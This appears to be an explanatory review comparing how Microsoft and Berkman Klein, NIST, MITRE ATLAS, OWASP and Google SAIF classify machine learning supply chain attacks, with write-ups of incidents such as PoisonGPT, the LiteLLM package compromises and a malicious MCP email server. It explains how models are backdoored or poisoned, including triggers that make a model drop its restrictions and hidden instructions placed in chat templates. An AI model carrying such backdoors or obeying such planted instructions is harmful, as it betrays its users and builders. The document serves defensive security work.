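# How five security frameworks classify machine learning supply chain attacks: Microsoft and Berkman Klein, Google SAIF, OWASP, NIST and MITRE ATLAS

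## Machine learning supply chains and how they are compromised

A machine learning (ML) supply chain is everything that a builder takes from others to make or run a model: data, models, software, hardware, hosting and tools. Few organizations make all of these themselves. A company that wants a chatbot will usually download a model that another organization has trained, adjust it, and connect it to software packages that volunteers or small firms maintain. In a supply chain attack, an attacker who cannot break into the company directly tampers with one of those parts and waits for the company to install it. Attacks of this kind have affected ordinary software for decades.

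Five widely used security frameworks cover machine learning supply chain attacks. They differ in which attacks they include in this category and which defenses they recommend, so a builder who uses only one as a checklist may miss something that another includes.

### What passes along the chain

The machine learning supply chain starts with data. Builders of large language models (LLMs, which read and write text) and image models collect most of their training data from the public web, and many start from a dataset that someone else has assembled. Training turns the data into a model, which is stored mostly as numbers called parameters or weights. Because training is expensive, most users prefer a pre-trained model, which someone else has already trained, and they either run it as is or train it further. They find it on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people publish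 and download models and datasets. Hubs also carry adapters, small add-on files that change how a larger model behaves. Many adapters are made with a training method called LoRA.

An application built around a model relies on dependencies, the software packages it needs to run. Python developers get most of theirs from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript developers use a similar registry, npm. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a team can end up running code from a project it has never heard of. Many teams then pack the application and its dependencies into a container image, a single bundle that a server can start, and run it on rented hardware. The application may include an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps by itself. The agent does this by calling agent tools, which are programs or services that can, for example, send an email or query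 a database. It often connects to them through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. An artifact is any file or package that passes along the chain, such as a dataset, model file, software package or container image.

*Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, takes an existing diagram of where ordinary software supply chains can be compromised and adapts it to openly published models. It keeps all eight points of attack. An attacker can submit an unauthorized change to the source, take over the source repository, get the producer to train from altered source, introduce a compromised dependency, interfere with the training process, upload a modified model, take over the model hub, or get a user to run a compromised model. Little changes except the labels, with "train" replacing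 "build" and "model hub" replacing "package registry". The paper acknowledges that ML researchers have studied attacks through training data extensively, but the attacks it collects, some real and some only potential, cover much more of the supply chain.

Defenders try to track all this with records. Provenance is a record of where an artifact came from and who changed it. A bill of materials lists every component in a system, with versions and sources. Signing attaches a cryptographic mark to a file, which shows who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance released jointly with agencies from seven other countries, points out that these checks compare a file with what the publisher released, so they miss any tampering before publication.

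### How it differs from an ordinary software supply chain

Reviewers can read a software package's source code to see what it does, but nobody can work out how a model will answer every question by looking at the numbers in its file, of which there may be billions. Attackers can exploit this through model poisoning, which means altering the model itself, for instance its parameters, so that it misbehaves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such changes are hard to detect before testing. Testing can also miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, because the tester would have to find the trigger by chance.

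Rebuilding the model to check it is also difficult. With some ordinary software, a user can compile the published source and confirm that the result matches the distributed file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends such reproducible builds for models too. Huynh and Hardouin argue in *PoisonGPT* that reproducing a model is practically impossible because randomness in the hardware and software prevents a second training run from producing the same weights, and that a large model would often cost too much to retrain anyway. Their employer, Mithril Security, was preparing to launch a provenance tool at the time, so they had an interest in the problem looking hard, but they are probably right about large models.

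Some formats for saving a model, of which Python's "pickle" is the best known, can store instructions that the computer carries out when a user loads the file. An attacker can hide conventional malware in such a file, and it will run even if the victim never uses the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites research from 2025 in which malicious files of this kind still got past the security checks of popular sharing platforms. Safer formats store the weights without executable code, which prevents this attack but does not protect against poisoned weights.

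The largest difference from conventional software supply chains is probably the data. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. An attacker can do this without touching the builder's code or servers, for example by editing a web page that ends up in a training set. Training sets are now far too large for people to read through.

### Incidents and demonstrations

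*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed how cheaply an outsider can gain control of part of a training dataset. Several large public image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh, sometimes years after the compilers looked at them. If a domain on the list has expired, whoever buys it decides what appears at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains and found that dataset users were still requesting images from them, though they served no poisoned images. From the domain prices, they calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Carlini and Andreas Terzis had earlier planted a backdoor in an image model by poisoning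 the same fraction of a smaller dataset, 300 images out of 3 million. The 2023 study trained no model on poisoned downloads, so its $60 estimate covers access to the data, not the damage an attacker could do with it.

PoisonGPT was a July 2023 demonstration in which Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. They used a published editing method to change one fact in its weights, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", so a user who mistyped or misread the name would have got the altered model. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril made the edit public.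 There is no count of victims, and Huynh described the model as "mostly an educational example with little impact". On the ToxiGen benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%, which Huynh and Hardouin took as a sign that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. But ToxiGen tests for toxic language, so a changed fact about the moon landing would not be expected to affect the score. The result is better evidence that a general check can miss a narrow change than that every check would miss it.

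In March 2026, attackers used a dependency to compromise LiteLLM, a Python package that lets developers call many companies' models through one interface. Developers and their automated systems install it some 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The dependency was Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's automated release pipeline. The pipeline didn't fix which version of Trivy to use and kept its publishing credentials in the same environment, so a compromised copy of Trivy could read them, according to the reconstruction in Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). On March 24, the attackers used the credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, leaving the package's public source code unchanged. The added code searched the victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets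 and sent them to an outside server, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group blamed for the wider campaign, in August.

Reports differ on the scale of the LiteLLM compromise. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 in the 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because it runs the registry, and most of the gap between the two counts seems to come from the length of the window. Neither count measures the number of victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. PyPI's count averages about 780 downloads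 a minute, a little under half of LiteLLM's usual 1,700 or so. From this, PyPI infers that 40 to 50% of installations automatically took the newest version, and the rest had "pinned" LiteLLM, meaning they had fixed its version in advance. FutureSearch found that 88% of 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because it used pinned packages.

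After LiteLLM rebuilt its release process and began signing its container images, an attacker compromised it again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second compromise to a key that LiteLLM accidentally put in a public repository in May. Staff noticed the key and removed it from view but never revoked it, and it eventually gave the attacker owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's code repositories. On October 21, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, in the company's words, and this time it went out as a container image too. Anyone who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid. The package stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target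 users* (Martin, 2026). Someone was testing the stolen cloud credentials within hours of the upload, but five days after the attack no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

The Postmark attack of September 2025 used a malicious agent tool to steal email. Postmark is a service for sending email from applications, and it maintains an official MCP server that lets an AI assistant send the mail. According to Koi Security, the company that found the malicious package, someone copied that server's code, added to it, and published the result on npm under the same name, "postmark-mcp". Postmark had never published its server on npm, so a developer who looked for it there found only the fake. Fifteen versions worked properly. The next one, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to September 17, contained a single new line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the attacker. Postmark and Koi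 both say the attacker patiently built trust over those fifteen versions, but by the dates in iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found*, the package was only two days old when it turned malicious. Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day is also uncertain. According to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025), it starts from a count of 1,500 downloads a week, then assumes that perhaps 20% were in use, which gives about 300 organizations, and that each might send 10 to 50 emails a day. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

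### The five frameworks

Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, the oldest of the five frameworks, in 2019. It classifies the ways ML systems fail, through attacks or by accident, and is written for lawyers and policymakers as well as developers and security staff.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a more technical attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose current edition dates from 2025. It is meant to give people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems a common terminology.

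MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, has maintained ATLAS since 2021 and issued new releases during 2026. ATLAS catalogues attacker behavior for security analysts and for teams that test defenses. It lists techniques, which are ways an attacker reaches a goal, and sub-techniques, which are more specific versions of a technique.

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, has published a ranked list of the ten main risks to LLM applications since 2023. The latest edition came out in August 2026. The list's readers are the developers and security teams who build these applications.

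Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 and later added a map of risks and controls. The map shows where in AI development each risk arises and who should deal with it.

Some organizations use several of these frameworks together. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, for example, labels the risks in its guidance with NIST's codes where it can, and refers readers to ATLAS and OWASP for more. A crosswalk is a full table that matches one framework's entries to another's.

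## Classifying by attack: Microsoft and Berkman Klein, NIST and MITRE ATLAS

Microsoft and Berkman Klein, NIST and MITRE all classify attacks by what the attacker does. Each framework has an entry with "supply chain" in its name, but these entries differ widely in scope. The entry in Microsoft and Berkman Klein's 2019 taxonomy covers one kind of tampering with a model, while the one in ATLAS extends to hardware, software and agent tools.

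### Microsoft and Berkman Klein

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven attacks on ML systems and six failures that happen without an attacker. The researchers wanted to give software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary, and they tried the taxonomy out on teams across Microsoft and on 23 outside partners. Because developers and lawyers often equated ML failures with familiar software attacks, such as data theft, the researchers tried to point out where ML failures differ from conventional ones, both technically and for policy.

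Entry 9, "Attacking the ML supply chain", concerns pre-trained models that developers download from a collection, such as the Model Zoo of the deep learning framework Caffe, and modify slightly. In the one-line summary, the attacker compromises the model while someone downloads it, but in the full entry, the attacker alters the hosted copy, which affects everyone who downloads it afterwards.

In the example for entry 9, an attacker puts malicious code into a popular image recognition model, which a developer then builds into a product. Siva Kumar and colleagues also cite earlier research on Caffe's collection, which found one model whose SHA-1 hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, did not match the one its developers had published, and another 22 models with no hash. They take the mismatch as a sign of tampering, but it is weak evidence, because a publisher who replaced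 the file and forgot to update the hash would cause the same mismatch. The 22 models without a hash seem more worrying, since their users had no fingerprint to check against.

Several attacks that also reach a builder through suppliers have their own entries. Poisoning (entry 2) contaminates the training phase. In one cited study, researchers made 8% of a medical dataset malicious, which changed the model's recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin by about 75% for half of the patients. Entry 10 covers a backdoor that a malicious provider plants when a customer outsources training, such as one that makes a classifier of US street signs read a stop sign as a speed limit only when the sign has a particular sticker on it. In entry 8, a malicious provider recovers the customer's training data. Entry 11 covers software dependencies, where the attacker exploits an ordinary bug, such as a buffer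 overflow, in a package that the system uses, rather than attacking the algorithms.

"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" also records whether each attack violates the traditional technical notion of access or authorization. It counts poisoning as no violation. One of its examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Anyone with a Twitter account could talk to Tay, so the people who corrupted it needed no special privileges. The paper counts entries 8 to 11 as violations, mostly because a trusted party misuses its access. That explanation fits a dishonest provider, but it is odd for entry 11, where an outsider could exploit the bug.

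The question matters to lawyers because computer crime laws often depend on unauthorized access. Siva Kumar and colleagues hoped that policymakers would use their categories to work out which attacks existing law covers. Even where they answer yes, they are cautious about whether the law applies. They write that putting malicious code into a model repository "feels like" a technical violation but may not fit existing legal regimes, and that with a malicious provider much depends on the contract. Under entry 9, they leave three legal questions open: whether a model repository fails in its duty of care if it doesn't check for tampering, whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a court to punish the attacker, and whether the developer who unknowingly used the model must compensate customers. For incident responders, the taxonomy became part of Microsoft's standard process for classifying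 newly discovered ML vulnerabilities. The access question presumably helps them too, since an attacker who needed no special access may leave no break-in to find.

Siva Kumar and colleagues prescribe no technical defenses, because these depend on the scenario, and refer engineers to a companion guide, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). The guide compares entry 9 to an app store that unknowingly hosts malware and rates it critical. It recommends using as few outside models and datasets as possible and including the remaining ones in threat modeling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. It also recommends strong authentication, access control and encryption between a company's systems and those of its suppliers. It doesn't suggest comparing hashes, although the Caffe example was about comparing them.

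Marshall and colleagues recommend training all sensitive models in-house to guard against a malicious provider. If a company discovers a provider's backdoor, it can no longer trust the model or any training data from that provider. For software dependencies, they refer readers to Microsoft's ordinary secure development practices and point out that the software under a model is still easier to attack than the model itself. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) also used the taxonomy to organize a "bug bar," a reference that helps responders decide how serious a reported flaw is.

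Marshall and colleagues considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or prevent it and builders depended on unvetted public datasets. They tell teams to assume an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. Teams should check the data every day for unexpected shifts, remove suspicious samples and choose learning algorithms that tolerate some poison. They also ask reviewers to identify every outside party in their supply chain, "not just open source software, but data providers as well". Yet the threats they list under this heading include entries 8 to 11 but not data poisoning, which has a separate heading.

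In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, threat-modeling specialist Adam Shostack welcomed both documents but criticized the taxonomy's access column. His example was the first attack listed, in which someone adds noise to an X-ray image so that the system classifies it as abnormal instead of normal. The taxonomy lists this attack as requiring no special privileges. Shostack replied that the attacker would still have to put the altered image back into the hospital's records, which requires permission to write to them, and that altering the image is itself a traditional form of misuse. He asked for either a diagram showing the system and the attacker's position in it or a precise definition of "misuse" and "traditional notions".

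Shostack was right about this, and the objection also applies to poisoning. Tay's attackers needed no special access, but in one of Marshall and colleagues' examples the attacker first breaks into the website of a company that supplies data on oil futures. Both attacks are poisoning, so a single yes or no for the whole category can't be correct.

The guide promises to change how readers view trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts of a system with different levels of trust, but he saw little more in this than a reminder to include the sources of training data. He also worried that so many review questions would leave the impression that threat modeling happens at the end of a project, under a security adviser. He suggested changing "how would you know?" to "how will you know?" in the question about poisoned data, so that a team would ask it before building anything.

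### NIST

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. For each, it sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants to damage: the system's availability, its integrity or someone's privacy. Generative AI has an extra heading for misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions. The index lists "Supply Chain Attacks" (NISTAML.05) alongside these headings, although it describes a route of attack rather than a goal.

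In both halves of the index, the only attack under NISTAML.05 is model poisoning (NISTAML.051). Data poisoning has the code NISTAML.013, which appears under availability in both halves and also under integrity for generative AI. Model poisoning has two other codes for predictive AI, one under availability and one under integrity.

The text covers more under supply chain attacks than the index does. Section 3.2, on supply chain attacks against generative AI, has subsections on both data poisoning and model poisoning. An analyst who read it would reasonably classify a poisoned web dataset as a supply chain attack, but would find no code for it under that heading in the index.

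Vassilev and colleagues leave out most other supply chain attacks because their subject is adversarial machine learning, which they limit to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems. A malicious Python package that steals passwords is outside that scope because it would work just as well on a company that did no machine learning. They write that AI inherits software's usual problems with dependencies and adds new ones, such as data collection, other people's models and plugins, and they consider all of these risks critical.

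Data poisoning qualifies because of how models learn, and the amount of training data makes it practical. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. An attacker needs to control only a relatively small part of this, for example by buying expired domains, as Carlini and colleagues did. Later stages of training are also exposed, because developers ask large numbers of people to write example answers or rate the model's output. A poisoned model might write insecure code, or drop its restrictions whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase.

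In model poisoning, the attacker offers other developers a pre-trained model that contains a backdoor or misbehaves on chosen inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both further training by the user and additional safety training.

Section 3.2.3 describes one fairly concrete defense against data poisoning. The provider of a web dataset publishes cryptographic hashes of its contents, and whoever downloads the data checks them. If someone has bought a domain that hosts some of the images and replaced them, the hashes no longer match. Like similar checks, this one misses poison added before publication. Developers can also filter out suspicious samples, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poison in a large collection may be very difficult.

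Their advice on poisoned models is more tentative. Scanning model files for known vulnerabilities addresses some supply chain risks but not hidden behavior in the weights. For that, they mention proposals to look for backdoors with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network compute, and to detect triggers while the model is running and counteract them. They also recommend treating any model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that malicious output can do little harm. This is probably the most useful recommendation, because it doesn't depend on finding the backdoor.

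In Section 4.2.2, Vassilev and colleagues explain why they are not more confident. Researchers keep designing attacks that are harder to detect, and users often cannot audit a model's weights. The section also cites work by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors that are undetectable even in theory. If these backdoors prove practical, Vassilev and colleagues write, stopping malicious insiders at every point in the supply chain will become more important, because inspecting the finished model would not be enough.

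### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) groups its techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at different stages of an attack. In the 2026.07 release, AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) falls under initial access, the tactic of gaining a first foothold in the victim's system. The attacker may need further access later to complete the attack. MITRE limits the technique to "the unique portions of the AI supply chain" and divides it into six sub-techniques, each with a maturity label. Roughly, "Feasible" means that a technique should work, "Demonstrated" that someone has shown it working in a realistic test, and "Realized" that attackers have used it.

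| Sub-technique | What the attacker tampers with | Added | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (.000) | Processors and other devices that run models | May 2021 | Feasible |
| AI Software (.001) | ML frameworks, developer tools and their dependencies | May 2021 | Realized |
| Data (.002) | Public datasets, or the labels on private ones | May 2021 | Realized |
| Model (.003) | Openly published models that others build on | May 2021 | Realized |
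| Container Registry (.004) | Container images in the victim's registry | April 2024 | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool (.005) | Tools that agents call, including MCP servers | March 2026 | Realized |

ATLAS uses the word "unique" broadly. AI Software includes everything that a common ML package depends on, much of which is ordinary code. An attacker can take over a legitimate package or publish a malicious one under a confusingly similar name. MITRE also mentions package names that language models invent. If a coding assistant recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can create it and wait for someone to install it. The data sub-technique is similarly broad, and covers a contractor attaching false labels to a company's private dataset.

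MITRE added agent tools most recently and cites the Postmark attack as an example. On the same date, it added two related techniques. In an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109), the attacker publishes a harmless component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update. In AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111), the attacker builds up downloads, stars and a history of real contributions to make a component look trustworthy. MITRE reasons that developers examine a new dependency more closely than an update to one they already use.

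In July 2026 MITRE also narrowed its definition of agent tool poisoning (AML.T0110). The tool's description, code or responses must make it behave differently than advertised. If a package is merely labelled an agent tool and delivers conventional malware, MITRE suggests classifying it as a malicious package or a software supply chain compromise. A different technique covers the case where a harmless tool fetches a web page containing malicious instructions.

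The container registry sub-technique covers attacks on the servers where organizations store container images. An attacker with write access replaces an image with an altered version under the same name, which people or automated systems then install as usual. The attacker can also alter any AI model in the image. Trend Micro, a security company, contributed a case study of such an attack (AML.CS0028). Its researchers found more than 8,000 container registries exposed to the internet, 70% of which allowed outsiders to write to them. They also found 1,453 AI models that an attacker could have exploited.

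These figures measure the opportunity for damage rather than the damage done. Trend Micro describes the case as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE labels the sub-technique "Demonstrated", which fits a researchers' exercise better than a criminal attack.

MITRE ATLAS has separate techniques for what happens before and after a supply chain compromise. Suppose an attacker alters a model and uploads it to a model hub, and a company then downloads and runs it. Altering the model is Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), and uploading it is Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115). The supply chain compromise occurs when the company brings the model into its system, and loading it is User Execution (AML.T0011). An analyst can therefore record an attack that was only partly completed, such as a poisoned model that nobody downloaded.

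The technique for publishing dates from July 2026 and has sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools. MITRE previously had separate techniques for datasets and models, *Publish Poisoned Datasets* (AML.T0019) and *Publish Poisoned Models* (AML.T0058), so older incident reports may use those codes. The 2026.07 release no longer lists AML.T0019.

User Execution now also includes model files that misbehave without exploiting a bug. Some formats package the weights with a template, which the software uses to arrange instructions and the user's words before passing them to the model. An attacker who edits the template can add hidden instructions without changing the weights, so comparing only the weights with the original would not reveal the change. MITRE added editing the template as a way of manipulating a model (AML.T0018.003) in July 2026 and labels it "Demonstrated".

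ATLAS also lists mitigations and links each one to the techniques it counters. MITRE links Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005) to the data and model sub-techniques, saying that it prevents tampering. This mitigation restricts who can reach an organization's internal model registry and training data, so it helps against an attacker who tries to change files the organization already holds. It does not protect against a public model that was malicious before the organization downloaded it, which is the main situation MITRE describes for the model sub-technique.

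Other mitigations deal more directly with outside components. MITRE recommends code signing to keep untrusted code from running, and recommends that developers sign their bills of materials too. An AI bill of materials, which can include the history of each dataset, helps an organization respond quickly when someone reports a vulnerability in a component. Verify AI Artifacts (AML.M0014) means checking the cryptographic checksum of every file, and Vulnerability Scanning (AML.M0016) includes searching model files for unsafe commands. MITRE says scanners should also handle corrupt model files, because attackers hide code in files that do not load completely.

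For poisoned data and models, MITRE recommends cleaning the training data and testing models for backdoor triggers. Organizations that use agents can give each tool only the permissions it needs and run it in an isolated environment, which limits the damage if the tool is malicious. A tool like the fake Postmark server would still be dangerous under these restrictions, because it can't work without permission to send email. None of the mitigations deals specifically with tampered processors.

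## Classifying by risk and control: OWASP and Google SAIF

OWASP and Google organize their frameworks around what can go wrong for the people who build AI systems, and recommend defenses for each risk. Classifying by risk lets them include problems that involve no attacker, such as violating a dataset's license. Both also list data poisoning separately from supply chain tampering.

### OWASP's draft list for machine learning

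OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 covers all ML systems, not only language models. Its supply chain entry, ML06:2023, covers the third-party software and services that ML engineers use. These include packages, model management software, model hubs and MLOps platforms, which automate model training and deployment. In a typical case, an attacker alters a copy of a popular Python package, uploads it to a public registry and waits for an ML project to install it.

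The preventive steps mostly come from ordinary software security. OWASP tells developers to verify package signatures, use repositories that vet their contents, keep packages up to date, review code and install packages in virtual environments. A Python virtual environment separates one project's packages from another's, but malicious code inside it can still read the user's files and passwords. The steps give little help with checking a model from a hub, although OWASP's definition includes hubs.

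Data poisoning (ML02), transfer learning attacks (ML07) and model poisoning (ML10) have their own entries. In a transfer learning attack, harmful behavior from an earlier round of training carries over when someone trains the model further. A backdoored model on a hub could therefore fall under ML06, ML07 or ML10, depending on whether the analyst focuses on the hub, the further training or the altered weights.

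The list is still a draft, at version 0.3. A third-party reference page, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, calls it dormant and says this leaves OWASP with thin coverage of traditional ML. A team building a medical image classifier, for example, has only an unfinished OWASP list to work from.

### The LLM list in 2023 and 2025

OWASP has kept its list for LLM applications more current. In the first edition, OWASP's *LLM05* named five supply chain weaknesses:

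- outdated or vulnerable software packages
- a vulnerable pre-trained model that the builder trains further
- poisoned crowd-sourced training data
- models that nobody maintains any more
- unclear terms that let a model's operator train on an application's sensitive data

The 2023 entry also covered plugins, an early kind of agent tool. In one example, a plugin that searches for flights generates fake links that lead users to a scam. In another, a supplier's compromised employee steals data or a model, so the entry covered theft as well as tampering. OWASP's ten preventive steps included using only reputable plugins and signing models and code. OWASP also recommended software bills of materials, but warned that they did not yet cover models or datasets.

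OWASP moved the entry from fifth place to third in the next edition, where it is titled *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*. The new version no longer mentions plugins, and OWASP also dropped the separate 2023 entry on insecure plugin design. Poisoned data is no longer one of the named supply chain risks. It appears only as one cause of a vulnerable model and as an example, and OWASP refers readers to the next entry, Data and Model Poisoning, for more.

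The 2025 edition has nine supply chain risks and ten mitigations. OWASP doesn't pair them, but most of the mitigations fit one risk better than the others.

| Risk in LLM03:2025 | What can go wrong | Closest mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable or outdated packages | An attacker exploits a known flaw | Scan and patch packages; keep a signed bill of materials |
| Licenses | The builder breaks the terms of a dataset or program | Keep an inventory of licenses and audit it |
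| Outdated models | Nobody fixes the model's security problems | Adopt a patching policy and use maintained versions |
| Vulnerable pre-trained models | The model has a backdoor or hidden bias | Test it by simulating attacks; look for anomalies in models and data |
| Weak provenance | An attacker takes over or imitates a supplier's account | Use verifiable sources; check signatures and hashes |
| Adapters | A malicious adapter corrupts a sound model | None specific to adapters |
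| Shared development | Someone tampers with a model during merging or conversion | Monitor and audit shared environments |
| On-device models | An attacker repackages an app with an altered model | Encrypt the model; verify the app and the device's firmware |
| Unclear terms | The operator trains on the application's sensitive data | Vet suppliers, their terms and their privacy policies |

Licensing problems and unclear terms can cause harm without an attacker. In OWASP's example of unclear terms, a model operator changes its terms so that customers must explicitly opt out of having their data used for training. If a customer misses the change, the model may memorize their sensitive data. Signatures and malware scans would not prevent this, so the mitigation is to read the terms and recheck them regularly.

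Adapters are a risk because a user may carefully check a large model and then add a small file from someone else. Some software that runs models can download an adapter and apply it to a model already in use. OWASP describes an attacker who infiltrates a supplier and alters an adapter while it is being made. The general advice on signatures and testing would apply, but a signature would not reveal the change if the supplier signed the altered file, and neither would testing the model before adding the adapter.

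OWASP warns that attackers can use model merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, to get around reviews. It says merged models were very popular on Hugging Face and topped a leaderboard there. It also warns about services that convert models between file formats, citing research by the security company HiddenLayer on a Hugging Face service that converted models to Safetensors, a format designed to be safe to load. A user trying to avoid malicious code could have received a tampered model from that service.

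OWASP's examples are less reliable than its list of risks. It describes PoisonGPT, which was a demonstration, as an actual attack. For on-device models, it cites a "real attack on predictive AI" that affected 116 Google Play apps, including some for face authentication and cash recognition. MITRE's record of what appears to be the same case describes an experiment by Microsoft researchers, who found 54 vulnerable apps. The two cases show that these attacks are possible but are not evidence that criminals have used them.

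In its mitigations, OWASP warns that someone can train a model to pass published benchmarks, and gives the example of an insurance model that scores well on safety tests but misbehaves on narrow triggers. It therefore recommends red teaming, in which testers simulate attacks, for the buyer's intended use. OWASP also describes anomaly detection and robustness tests as emerging techniques that may be easier to run during red teaming than routinely during development. A small team would probably get more from checking hashes and keeping an inventory, since these are established practices.

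### The 2026 edition

The supply chain entry is now LLM04:2026, and its scope is close to that of 2025. An SC Media article produced with OWASP says the entry covers outside models, training data, adapters and model artifacts as well as ordinary dependencies. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* adds conversion pipelines and serving frameworks (the programs that run a model and answer requests to it).

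The newest attack in the entry, which ATLAS also covers, is "slopsquatting", OWASP's name for registering package names that coding assistants have invented. According to HackerDNA, the 2026 entry also warns that switching from pickle to safer file formats reduces the risk without removing it, because a backdoor can also sit in the computational graph of an ONNX file. ONNX is a common format that stores a model's weights and a graph of the calculations to carry out. A scanner that looks only for executable Python code could miss such a backdoor.

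Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the entry's subject as including "artifact-trust failure", which presumably means accepting a file without good evidence of where it came from. HackerDNA's summary for security testers is narrower. It covers dependency confusion, where an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one, and unsafe file loading. A conventional tester can check for both, but the summary leaves out models with harmful weights in a file that is safe to load.

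Data and Model Poisoning is still a separate entry, now LLM05:2026. It covers corruption before or during training, and corruption of material that an application retrieves while it runs. A poisoned public dataset can fall under both LLM04, which concerns whether the builder should have trusted the source, and LLM05, which concerns how the data affected the model. HackerDNA points out that a builder can't patch a poisoned model like an ordinary bug, and has to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it.

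OWASP also drew a diagram of how the ten risks combine in an attack. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes the outer ring as ways into a system, the middle ring as weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the center as the final harm. Attacks normally move inward, but according to a note on the diagram, some supply chain attacks cause harm directly. OWASP gives no example. The LiteLLM credential theft seems to fit, since the malware took the credentials without involving the model.

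Eric found that on August 12, more than a week after the new list came out, OWASP's main page for the project still listed the 2025 edition as the latest, so readers may want to check which edition they have.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 risks

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents, and its classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 (about 86%) to sort them by risk. ReversingLabs reports that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The community vote counted for three quarters of each ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders kept the data's share small so that one unusual year could not outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter enough to change a risk's rank when the vote and the data differed widely.

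The two sources differed most over prompt injection, where text given to a model makes it behave in ways the developer did not intend, and over misinformation. Prompt injection ranked first, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop it, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Misinformation did poorly in the vote but appeared often in the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh.

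Supply chain fell from third to fourth because Excessive Agency, the risk of giving an AI system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third. No other risk overtook supply chain, so its lower rank is poor evidence that supply chain attacks have become less common or less harmful, and not a good reason for a team to cut its defenses against them.

The incident data probably give a better picture of vulnerable packages than of poisoned models. A backdoor that nobody has discovered can't appear in a database, and vulnerability databases record flaws in software more readily than suspicious behavior in a model's weights. OWASP's explanation for prompt injection may well be right, but an incident count alone can't show whether people defend well against a risk or the risk was small to begin with.

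The project leaders mainly advise designing systems so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, much as NIST recommends for untrusted models. This helps less against a malicious package, which can act before any model runs and has whatever access the developer's machine or server gives it. To limit that damage, teams have to apply the same idea to the machines where they install and build software, for example by keeping publishing credentials away from tools that don't need them.

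### OWASP's agentic supply chain entry

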